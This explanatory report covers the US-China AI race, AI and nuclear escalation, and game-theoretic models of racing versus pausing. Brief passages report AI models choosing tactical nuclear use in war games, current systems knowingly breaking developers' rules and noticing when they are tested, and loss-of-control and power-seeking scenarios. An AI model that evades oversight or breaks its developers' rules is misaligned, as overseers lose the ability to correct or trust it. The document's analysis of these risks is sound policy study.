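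Threatening to use an automated system might sometimes prevent a fight. The political scientist Michael Horowitz has imagined Kennedy programming one to fire on any Soviet ship that crossed the American blockade of Cuba in 1962. Soviet leaders who doubted that Kennedy would order an attack might have believed that the system would fire, and turned their ships back. But the system would have had to interpret ambiguous incidents without starting a nuclear war. During the real crisis, American depth charges hit a Soviet submarine, whose captain could not reach Moscow and came close to firing a nuclear torpedo.

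An AI could also create a nuclear crisis without controlling any nuclear weapons. Stephen Herzog of the Middlebury Institute gives the example of the United States trying to destroy a Chinese target with a conventional missile from thousands of miles away. If the launch fails, an AI managing the battle might reassign the strike to a submarine just off the Chinese coast. This would be efficient, but it could leave China seconds rather than minutes to decide whether it is under nuclear attack.

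AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments are unlikely to let machines launch nuclear weapons, but that machine speed and miscalculation could make people more likely to launch them. Several governments have recently promised that humans will remain in charge, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that all nuclear powers would keep to this. They also warn that leaders may trust an AI's judgement too much in a crisis, and that an adversary might manipulate the AI. Third parties could add to the confusion with convincing fakes. During the short conflict between India and Pakistan in 2025, misinformation flooded social media in both countries and pushed them towards more aggressive positions.

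War games played by AI models have produced conflicting results. In early 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran 21 simulated conflicts between three AI models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) over matters such as borders, scarce resources and the survival of a regime. The conflicts averaged about 16 turns, and the models could choose anything from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one model used a tactical nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 conflicts (95%), according to Tech Newsday's *AI war games show high rates of nuclear escalation* (2026).

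Other AI players have been more careful. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), AI players faced a border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries. They made nuclear demonstrations but avoided war over several turns, showing more restraint than League and Dawson had expected. In a Taiwan Strait game described in NSI's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a human team kept escalating the confrontation with China, while an AI team played defensively and tried to limit it.

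Payne's models are now out of date, and the conflicts he simulated were abstract. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* concludes that such results offer little insight into how real crises escalate, and recommends using models to explore detailed scenarios without treating the outcome as a forecast. A more immediate concern than a chatbot choosing nuclear targets, which no government has announced plans to allow, is that officers will ask one for advice. The top American general in South Korea has told reporters that he regularly consults ChatGPT about command decisions. Researchers have made models less warlike by changing their instructions, so an officer seeking advice in a crisis might get a different answer if he worded the question differently.

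## Are the United States and China racing to superintelligence?

The United States and China are competing hard over AI, but it is doubtful that both governments are racing to superintelligence. Washington calls the competition a race, though it has both tightened and loosened limits on chip exports to China. Beijing says it wants cooperation and talks mostly about using AI in industry, while some Chinese companies are trying to build AI that improves itself. The United States is ahead, probably by more in compute than in the quality of its publicly available models.

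A government's statements are a poor guide to its actions, and neither is enough to establish how close it is to its rival. A country could race in secret, or announce a race mainly to please voters. It could also come close to superintelligence without trying to build it.

### What Washington says and does

In 2024 a congressional commission proposed a new Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). In July 2025 the White House made the race official policy, though with a vaguer goal. The summary of its *America's AI Action Plan* begins by saying that America is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, but it doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. Most of the aims it lists are ordinary industrial policy, such as lighter regulation, a bigger electricity grid and more skilled workers.

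A government can want its companies to dominate the AI market without wanting superintelligence. That distinction may not reassure officials in Beijing, because "global dominance" is also what many strategists expect superintelligence to give its owner.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that companies "pace the frontier". Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. Trump played down the calls for a slowdown and proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" By late November his tone had changed somewhat. The LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports him saying that superintelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI.

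Export controls are the American government's most race-like policy, because they are meant to slow China down. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), a digest of its work on Chinese AI, explains that the controls have for years forced Chinese laboratories to train models on weaker chips. But in December 2025 Trump announced he would let Nvidia sell China its powerful H200 chip in exchange for a quarter of the proceeds. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, called the decision "nuts".

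Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen advanced chip export controls* made the case for selling the chips on the premise that AI progress had levelled off. The acceleration of 2026 has since contradicted that premise. CNAS analysts objected that the sales threatened one of America's main advantages. Whoever was right, a government convinced that superintelligence was near and would decide the balance of power would hardly have sold its rival the means to build it. Rendall and colleagues cite the repeated loosening of controls as a sign that Washington has not consistently adopted a racing posture.

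Policy tightened again in November 2026, when Washington imposed new curbs on AI chips around the time of Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen. *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), from the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, reports that analysts expected the curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington to test the two countries' fragile détente. Enforcement is also a problem. *Chips, spies and a lame duck* (Kuo and Kuo, 2026) discusses allegations that restricted Nvidia chips reached China through Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm, as well as reports that the administration failed to act when it first learned of the risk.

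Other American policies also seem odd for a country racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues note that the mass dismissals of early 2025 targeted most federal employees who worked on AI. The Pentagon has also labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The Chinese commentator Zhou Li (周力) takes this as evidence of a deep conflict within the American government over who controls AI, in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (2026). The original Manhattan Project was a secret programme under a single military command, whereas today private American companies are racing each other to develop AI. The government usually encourages them but sometimes fights them.

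### What Beijing says it wants

China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 treats AI mainly as a way to modernise the economy. Its slogan is "AI+", meaning using AI in as many industries and public services as possible. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), an article for a Communist Party journal, Yang Jianlei (杨建磊) quotes the plan's aim of a "revolutionary leap" in productive forces. He describes AI as a new production tool, in the Marxist sense, and dismisses both the panic that machines will replace people and the belief that algorithms can solve everything.

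Chen Zhimin's (陈志敏) *中国引领人工智能全球治理的三重路径* (2026), in the *People's Daily*, lists more specific goals for the same period, including advances in basic theory, AI chips and cloud computing. China could achieve all of them without building superintelligence, but it would then be much better placed to build it. Yang also writes of "extraordinary measures" and of the state's ability to concentrate resources on risky long-term research. In many respects, a plan for economic growth would look like the early stages of a race.

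Xi told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should be a symphony of global cooperation, not one country's solo. The state news agency 新华社 (Xinhua) repeats the line in *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026). Xi also objected to countries stretching the idea of national security to cover AI. Chinese leaders may believe all this, but they would have reason to say it anyway, because China is behind and wants access to foreign chips.

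CNAS considered four interpretations of China's approach to AGI and concluded that it was a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it is not the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley, and it might never become one. *Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) similarly places Chinese AI policy in a long history of treating science as a means of development and state-building. On that reading, Beijing would be investing heavily in AI even if the United States were not.

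### What Chinese companies are trying to build

Chinese companies have more ambitious goals than those in the official documents. Zhipu, one of the country's leading developers, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, the process behind an intelligence explosion, "a very plain idea", as jacquesthibs reports.

These companies strike jacquesthibs as "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they take AGI seriously but give little thought to artificial superintelligence. This may be accurate, but it isn't very reassuring, because if Zhipu built a model that trained its own successors, the result would not depend on whether its managers had been thinking about superintelligence. But both remarks are about aims, and a company can want a self-training model for years before it has one.

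Some Chinese engineers feel that they are in a race. In September a DeepSeek researcher, Liu Shengyu, wrote on his blog that within a year AI would probably match him at his speciality, writing the low-level code that runs models on chips. If he stopped working, he reasons, other companies would end his career in the same way, so he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". In the post, which Zhang (2026) translates in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Liu also says he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the most advanced AI. Liu is one engineer describing a race between companies, but the same reasoning applies to countries, and American laboratories similarly distrust China.

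Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, has wondered whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to run into the risks that worry Americans. He suggested that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" to get there, as Thorbecke (2026) reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*

Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Zhipu, which are among China's leading developers, have also published the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of recent flagship models, so anyone with enough computers can run them. This would be a strange choice for companies racing for a decisive advantage, because the US military can download the models too. It makes more sense for companies that are behind and want customers. They could stop publishing if they took the lead, or if the government decided that a model was too valuable to share.

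### The *Qiushi* warning

On 16 November 2026, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), published an unusually blunt warning about AI. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), Qing Yuan (青原) writes that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, which could even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan thinks no single country could contain such risks.

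The translation of the key phrase, 智能爆发, is disputed. Some Chinese readers take it to mean a looser "intelligence burst", which could describe a boom in AI without runaway self-improvement. The rest of the article supports the stronger reading, because Qing Yuan describes AI as a technology that can repeatedly improve itself and says that advanced AI agents already show signs of continuous "self-evolution".

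The bigger dispute is about whose view this is. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI policy, calls it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Others may read it as the journal's own opinion and not a change of policy. The text is consistent with either view. Qing Yuan quotes Xi repeatedly, and the demand that AI always remain under human control comes from Xi's speech in Shanghai. But Qing Yuan doesn't attribute the sentence about human survival to Xi or to any Party decision.

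求是网 (Qiushi Online)'s *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), a shortened version of the article published on the journal's website on 27 November, repeated that sentence word for word. The editors evidently didn't regard it as a mistake. The reprint is weak evidence of what the leadership thinks, though, because a journal will promote its own articles.

The warning was less new among Chinese scientists. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Andrew Yao, one of China's most eminent computer scientists, calling for attention to "existential risks" from AI. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. These statements are real, though MIRI has an interest in finding them because it campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence.

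Officials had sounded different two months earlier, in September, when Beijing dismissed American warnings about extinction as "fearmongering". Thorbecke thought the government was more worried that people would use AI to tear society apart. Some officials may have changed their minds since then, or the Party may object to the warnings mainly when Americans use them to argue that China should slow down.

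Qing Yuan's article leaves room for companies to experiment. It blames "certain countries" for repeated export controls, which it links to a decline in trust that has delayed cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. It recommends that governments start with less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and public health. A reader in Washington could therefore see the article as both a sincere expression of fear about losing control of AI and a request for more chips.

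### How far ahead is the United States?

China's best public models are close behind America's. Zhou reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests AI models, ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3 fourth out of 189 models after its release in July 2026, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. In one test of reasoning about software vulnerabilities, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5, more than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 or Anthropic's Mythos 5. Zhou also writes that such models cost much less to use than comparable American ones, sometimes less than a tenth as much, and concludes that the gap is narrowing.

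A ranking shows the order of the models but not how far apart they are, and it goes out of date quickly. American companies have released stronger models since July. The delay between the two countries, meaning the number of months a Chinese model takes to match an American model's score, is more useful for thinking about a race. Suppose American models gain 20 points a year on some test and the best Chinese model is 10 points behind. The delay is then six months. If progress speeds up to 40 points a year and the gap stays at 10 points, the delay falls to three months. If the delay stays at six months instead, the gap grows to 20 points. The delay can also shrink while the gap grows, as it would if the gap rose to 15 points.

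Public tests also don't cover models that companies haven't released. If an American company uses its best model internally for three months before releasing it, and a Chinese company releases its own immediately, a six-month gap between their public models means a real gap of nine months. The time before release matters most for superintelligence, because a company would probably use its best model for AI research before selling it.

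Some of China's progress comes from copying. CNAS describes "adversarial distillation", in which developers gain unauthorised access to an American model and train their own on its outputs. This is a fast way to catch up, but a company that relied on it would struggle to overtake the models it was copying. Distillation also gives China a reason not to damage American laboratories, as Mueller argued about stealing AGI.

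The American lead in compute is better established, because people on both sides acknowledge it. CNAS says export controls have left China with a compute deficit. Yang concedes that China still depends on others for high-end training chips and that foreign companies dominate the main software for building models. He adds that Chinese researchers are better at improving other people's ideas than at inventing their own.

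Compute could matter more than today's rankings suggest. A rival can copy a model whose weights are published, but it still needs chips to run a million copies as researchers and test their ideas. If AI research came to depend on automated researchers, the country with more chips could turn a small lead in models into a larger one. Decisions about chip exports may therefore affect the race more than any speech about winning it. Janet Egan and Michelle Nie of CNAS would also restrict chipmaking machines, which would limit China's chip production for years as well as its current purchases.

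China has the advantage in electricity. The White House admits that American generating capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly expanded its grid, and Yang lists plentiful, stable power first among China's strengths. Zhou reports that many in the industry think power is replacing chips as the main constraint on AI. If they are right, the United States could find it harder to use its lead in chips, though China can't make up for missing chips with electricity alone.

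### Does talk of a race help to create one?

Americans who think the race is real often argue that the United States should slow down for safety but can't unless China does, and that China won't (Thompson, 2026, *How China Thinks About AI*). The stakes seem to justify worrying about losing the race. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) warned that American economic and military dominance "will evaporate" if China gains a decisive advantage in AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* grants that the more powerful AI will be, the more it matters that "the free world get it first", but argues that safety rules would hardly affect the American lead.

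The best argument for seeing a race is that China has capable companies close behind the leaders, several of them want AI that improves itself, and the state could put its resources behind one of them at any time. This argument holds even if Beijing has no secret plan. Beijing's public modesty is also what one would expect from a government that was behind and hoped its rival would relax.

In a chapter that Rendall and colleagues quote, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit when the government fears China. In August 2026, for example, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Rendall and colleagues compare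 this to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. They also point out that neither country has imposed the secrecy or technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

Ó hÉigeartaigh is persuasive about the Chinese government, whose plans and speeches contain little about superintelligence, but less so about Chinese companies, given the statements from Zhipu and Tencent. A claim can also be true even if a lobbyist has a motive for making it.

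A false belief that a race is under way could start one. Rendall and colleagues fear that China may feel compelled to race if it becomes convinced that the United States is racing. Suppose each government values the outcome at 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. If it thinks the other will race with probability p, holding back is worth 4(1 − p) on average and racing is worth 3(1 − p) + 2p, or 3 − p. Holding back is better only if p is below one third. Two governments that both wanted to avoid a race would therefore still race if each thought there was a 40% chance that the other would.

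Governments fall into this trap only if they would rather hold back together than win. If racing alone were worth 5 to them, because they wanted dominance for its own sake, they would race whatever they believed about the other side. Much of the argument over whether talk of a race is dangerous is about which kind of government is in power in Washington and Beijing. Daniel Remler of CNAS wants to drop the race framing for a different reason. He argues that Chinese AI can threaten American security however far behind it is, so officials should measure the danger directly instead of asking who is winning.

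Beliefs about the other side also affect the risk of war. In the earlier example based on Patell and Guest's doubts, Chinese leaders were only 70% sure of each of three things, so they put the chance of a ruinous American advantage at 34%. If they were 85% sure of each, the chance would be 61%. American boasts about winning make it seem more likely that the United States is about to gain a decisive advantage, and the phrase "global dominance" makes it seem more likely that it would use that advantage to destroy other governments. Fairly modest changes in how Chinese leaders interpret American rhetoric could therefore nearly double their estimate of the danger.

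The *Qiushi* article bears on the remaining doubt about whether such an advantage is possible. Rendall and colleagues observe that leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a preventive war over it, but also less likely to guard against losing control of it. If Xi and his colleagues came to share Qing Yuan's view, they would have more reason to cooperate with Washington on safety, and also more reason to fear an American intelligence explosion.

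Mistakes in Washington could be just as dangerous. China's efforts to make its own chips and build more data centres would look much the same whether it was trying to put AI in every factory or secretly racing to superintelligence. American officials who were already sure that China was racing would be inclined to see these efforts as proof, and might then look for ways to stop them.

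## Does racing make either country safer?

If both countries race, both probably become less safe, because each takes more risks and neither gets much further ahead. A country could still be safer racing than not racing if its rival was going to race anyway. Whether the two could stop together depends largely on how bad their leaders think losing control of AI would be compared with losing to the other country.

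A country with a long lead could slow down and use the time to work on safety. But it would first have to race to gain that lead, and its rival might attack in the meantime.

### The case for a long lead

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that the United States should be far enough ahead of China to "cash in" part of its lead when it needs to reduce the risk of losing control of AI. He expects that at some point in an intelligence explosion, the people in charge will need to stop for perhaps six months to make sure they can trust systems much cleverer than themselves, or may have to move a large share of their compute from improving AI to controlling it. They could do this with a two-year lead, but with a two-month lead they would probably not dare, for fear that China would build superintelligence first.

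He thinks a treaty could not do the same job. A government that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also see that being a few months behind could mean being behind for ever. Nuclear arms control in the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of weapons each, so if one had cheated by building more, the other could still have destroyed it. He likens a ban on superintelligence instead to an agreement to have no nuclear weapons at all, under which a country that cheated with a crash programme could soon threaten everyone else.

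Aschenbrenner would therefore offer China a deal only once it was clear that the United States would win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept non-proliferation and safety rules. His precedent is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, which offered countries help with civilian nuclear power and had American military strength behind it.

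He wants a world in which people can go on correcting their mistakes, and he fears that a Chinese victory would let the Communist Party end that possibility for good. He says he doesn't know what the right values are, so his objection isn't simply that American values are better. Anyone who shares his fear will accept a good deal of risk to stay ahead.

### How much time would a lead buy?

A leader that stops work loses its lead gradually. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up the leader's discoveries. When the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to pick up. In the paper's main example, the follower starts six months behind, gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader, and needs 12 months to catch up.

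Gan takes many of his other numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In that scenario, full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, and Gan assumes that a year's pause for safety work would cut this to about 40%. On those figures, a six-month lead would be long enough to cover the whole pause, though the two countries would be level at the end of it. The figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured how much of China's progress comes from American discoveries.

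If Gan is roughly right, even a lead well short of two years is worth having. But the leader may struggle to extend its lead by going faster, because faster progress gives its rival more to copy. Gan finds that the follower takes longer to catch up if it can copy less or if its own research is slower. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in only 4.4 months instead of 12. These findings support Aschenbrenner's advice to guard the laboratories against theft, and the American policy of restricting chips, more than they support simply going faster.

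Gan also finds that a leader can make the world less safe by slowing down alone. Some of the rules he tests lower the risk from the leader's own AI but raise the total risk, because they slow the leader late in the process and let a less careful follower catch up when both have very capable systems. This is probably the best argument against stopping unilaterally.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States could carry out the rest of Aschenbrenner's plan. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and then either intimidate Beijing into accepting its terms or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. It would also have to want to use its lead to improve safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. American companies are also racing each other, so a long lead over China would not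 by itself give any of them time to spare.

China's best public models are already close behind America's, so the United States would have to race to build most of the lead that Aschenbrenner recommends.

### If it is worth racing for, is it worth attacking over?

Katzke and Futerman answer the case for racing by accepting its premises and arguing that they lead somewhere else. As *The Manhattan Trap* sets them out, people who want to race assume that:

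1. The first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage over states without it.
2. Governments know this.
3. Governments act rationally and put their own survival first.

If all this is true, China's leaders would see an American superintelligence project as a threat to their survival, and might attack before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States could avoid that risk, and find a problem with each. If China didn't realise what superintelligence would mean, they say, the United States would have no reason to race. Keeping the project secret would be difficult, because data centres and their electricity use are hard to hide. And if China held back because it thought it could still win, the race would be so close that nobody would have time for safety.

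If China can steal American research, it will keep up, and the United States will have gained little by racing. But security good enough to prevent theft would leave China with one fewer alternative to attacking.

These three premises are not enough to conclude that China would attack. An attack must also have a reasonable chance of working, and its expected harm to China must be less than that of defeat. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, disputes that threats of such an attack are credible, because neither country has the means to carry them out without using nuclear weapons. If that is correct, a rational Chinese government that feared superintelligence might race harder, spy more or try to negotiate, without ever attacking. So the premises show that racing carries some risk of war, but not how large that risk is.

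Katzke and Futerman also dismiss the possibility of Chinese complacency too quickly. A government might want a head start over a rival that has not yet noticed the danger but will later. This was roughly Aschenbrenner's position in 2024.

Their point about a close race is much harder for Aschenbrenner to answer. A rival that is close behind can still hope to catch up, which is a reason not to attack. A long lead gives the leader time to work on safety but takes away that reason. Aschenbrenner partly concedes this, writing that the incentives for a first strike will at first be "tremendous" and that countries will want to disable enemy data centres before someone pulls irreversibly ahead. The US would offer Beijing his proposed deal at that moment, when an American promise not to interfere would be hardest to believe.

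The argument about losing control is stronger, because it doesn't depend on guessing what China would do. Superintelligence could give one state a decisive advantage only if AI improved extremely fast, since otherwise other states would keep up. But such fast improvement would also make AI hardest to control, because methods that worked on one system might fail on its much more capable successor a few weeks later. People who race for a decisive advantage are therefore counting on the conditions in which they are most likely to lose control of their AI.

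Katzke and Futerman add that winning the race might not save American democracy. The few people who controlled the winning system would have the same advantage over other Americans that the United States had over China, which would make a coup much easier.

None of this shows that stopping would be better. In one of Katzke and Futerman's own examples, American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance of China building it if they don't. If they think a Chinese victory would be as bad as losing control, they will go ahead. An agreement would make stopping the better choice only if it brought the chance of China building superintelligence below 10%.

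Katzke and Futerman think such an agreement is possible because they see the race as a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back together than race, and races only if it expects the other to. They assign each country a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. Their table swaps the last two payoffs, which contradicts their text. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too. They conclude that verification could be good enough even if it is far from perfect.

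That conclusion depends heavily on giving a country that holds back alone a payoff of 0, which is only slightly worse than the payoff for a race. Yet the argument started from the premise that such a country would be at its rival's mercy. If the payoff were −10, a country would need to be 58% sure that its rival would hold back for holding back to be the better choice.

### What does hurrying do to safety?

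Rendall and colleagues see defeat, war and loss of control as the three dangers of racing. At most one country can win, so if both expect racing to make them safer, at least one is wrong. Even the winner may lose control of its AI.

A race makes losing control of AI more likely in several ways. Developers have less time to learn how to control the AI, and researchers who might have worked on that problem make AI more capable instead. Both countries keep their methods secret, so neither can learn from the other's mistakes, and the public can't discuss risks it doesn't know about. The least cautious developer may also decide the outcome for everyone. If five developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, and their mistakes are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them goes ahead. A 2020 survey counted 72 projects to build AGI in 37 countries,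 although few could have competed with the leading companies.

It is much less clear how likely people are to lose control. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40% saw at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rendall and colleagues point out that current systems sometimes knowingly break their developers' rules and can often tell when they are being tested. These are reasons to take the danger seriously, but they don't show that a superintelligence would seize power.

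Miles Brundage's "Unbridled AI Competition Invites Disaster", a 2025 paper in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns of corner-cutting, and this extends to security. Cutting corners on security is especially foolish for a country that wants a long lead, because one theft could wipe out the lead. Kreps argues for moving quickly to shorten a period of dangerous uncertainty, but a country could get through that period faster and still end up with an AI that it can't control or protect from theft.

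Officials might accept these risks knowingly. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and fear that a government might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control rather than fall behind.

The two countries could reduce the danger somewhat even while racing, because neither gains if the other loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues suggest that countries similarly share methods of controlling AI. Governments would probably be slower to share a method that also made AI more useful.

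### The race as a game

Several researchers have used game theory to work out when two self-interested countries would stop racing. They look for an equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither country could do better by changing only its own, even if the outcome is bad for both.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND study, models two countries that each choose between steady and accelerated development without knowing the other's choice. It assumes that exactly one of them will develop AGI. That country gets A and the other gets B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the steady country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents dangers such as uncontrolled AI, new weapons and war.

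Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 25%. The table shows the average result for each country as the cost rises, with the American result first.

| Choices | Cost of 1 | Cost of 3 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both steady | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| Only the US accelerates | 7, 3 | 5, 1 | −2, −6 |
| Only China accelerates | 3, 7 | 1, 5 | −6, −2 |
| Both accelerate | 5, 5 | 3, 3 | −4, −4 |

When the cost is 1, the United States does better by accelerating whatever China does, because it gets 7 instead of 6 if China is steady and 5 instead of 3 if China accelerates. China is in the same position. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries accelerate and get 5, although each would get 6 if both stayed steady.

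When the cost c is 3, a country that accelerates alone gets 5, which is less than the 6 it gets if neither accelerates. Steady development by both is now an equilibrium. This holds whenever c exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B), the average gain, before subtracting c, from accelerating while the rival doesn't. In this example, that gain is 2.

Both countries accelerating also remains an equilibrium, however high the cost. Even at a cost of 10, a country facing an accelerating rival gets −4 by accelerating too and −6 by staying steady, because the rival has already exposed both countries to the danger and holding back doesn't avoid it. A higher cost reduces how much a country needs to trust its rival, but doesn't remove the need. A country should stay steady only if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is above 2/c, which is 67% when the cost is 3 and 20% when it is 10.

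This result assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If the added danger lowered each country's payoff by more than 2, staying steady would be the better reply even to a rival that accelerated.

Abraham and colleagues also study a version in which AGI might arrive in any round, and the countries choose again each round until it does. In the meantime, each country earns something from ordinary AI and can punish the other for cheating by accelerating from then on. Suppose again that the cost is 1, and that each country earns 1 from a round in which both develop steadily, 0.5 from a round in which both accelerate, and 1.5 from a round in which it alone accelerates. Their formula then implies that a deal holds only while the chance of AGI arriving in the current round is below 50%. The two countries could cooperate for years and then stop when AGI seemed likely to arrive soon, which is similar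 to what Aschenbrenner predicts.

Repeated dealings don't always help countries cooperate. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) starts with a game in which both economies would grow fastest if the countries cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other. Adding AGI-related "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry worse. A country may be too weak to punish a cheat in a later round if the cheat has gained such a weapon. Root finds conditions for cooperation after adding dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of the technology to others.

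### How bad would losing control have to be?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, measure the cost of losing control against the value of winning. If the winner takes everything, a safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −C to both countries. Each country either races or pauses to make its AI safe. A country that races has a better chance of beating one that pauses, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. Depending on C and on how far ahead one country is, the two find themselves in one of four "strategic worlds":

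- **Preemption:** both race, and no other outcome is stable.
- **Trust:** both would rather pause together, but each will race if it expects the other to.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses and the follower races.
- **Safe Harmony:** both pause.

According to the paper's formulas, two equal countries that are fairly sure how to build superintelligence move from Preemption to Trust when C reaches about 1.6, meaning that the drop from defeat to catastrophe is about 1.6 times as large as the drop from victory to defeat. Mutual stopping is stable from that point. When C is above about 8.9, each country does better to pause whatever its rival does, so neither needs to trust the other.

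Abraham and colleagues never reach that last point, however much harm they assume a disaster would do. In their game, if one country accelerates, disaster follows whatever the other does. In the game that Roussel and colleagues analyse, a country that pauses while an equally matched rival races still has an 18% chance of winning, and if it wins, it does so safely. Pausing therefore cuts the overall chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%, which is worthwhile if catastrophe is bad enough.

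A lead changes the values of C at which each country does best to pause. Suppose one country would have a 90% chance of winning if both paused. It does best to pause, whatever the other does, once C is above about 1, but the follower joins it only if C is above about 3.7. Between those values, the leader pauses and the follower races, so the leader's caution achieves little. Above 3.7, the only stable outcome is that both pause. This gives some support to Aschenbrenner's hope that a clear lead could produce a settlement, provided that the follower is frightened enough of losing control.

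A leader who would rather die than live under communism has a C of about 0, and will race. Other leaders might put C at 10 or 1,000. Roussel and colleagues think C is rising, and cite open letters by AI scientists, opinion polls, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. These are evidence of public and official concern, but not of how Trump or Xi would weigh a catastrophe against a defeat.

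The boundaries depend on the other assumptions. If racing carries a 5% risk of catastrophe instead of 15%, mutual stopping becomes stable only at a C of about 2.9. If the loser still gets 30% of the benefits, the boundary falls from 1.6 to about 0.8. Sharing the benefits could therefore help an agreement as much as a large increase in the fear of catastrophe.

The game also includes the rather optimistic assumption that if both countries pause, one of them still ends up with superintelligence that is certain to be safe. The result is therefore a better argument for careful, slow development than for a permanent ban.

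Other models have the same three ranges of risk. At low risk, racing is the only stable outcome; at middling risk, racing and restraint are both stable; and at high risk, only restraint is stable. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose how fast to improve AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Once AI gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible.

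The companies are better off if both develop AI only as fast as safety research advances than if both race, provided the yearly risk from racing exceeds (1 − g)(α − β). The term g is the speed of safety research as a share of the top speed of AI development, and α − β is the rate at which profits grow if both companies go at top speed. If profits would grow by 10% a year and safety research moves at half the top speed, the threshold is about 5% a year. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. They find that restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide new capabilities for a time, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

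The thresholds are much higher in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). Two players who always develop safely can expect to win 59 each. A player who is always unsafe against a safe rival can expect 121.6 if it avoids disaster. If players can only be always safe or always unsafe, racing is the only stable outcome until the chance of disaster exceeds about 52%, and it remains a stable outcome until that chance reaches 92%. The thresholds are this high because a player who meets disaster only wins nothing. A government that thought extinction much worse than winning nothing should stop racing at a far lower risk. The experiment's main finding, that falling behind drives unsafe development, fits the reckless follower in Roussel's model.

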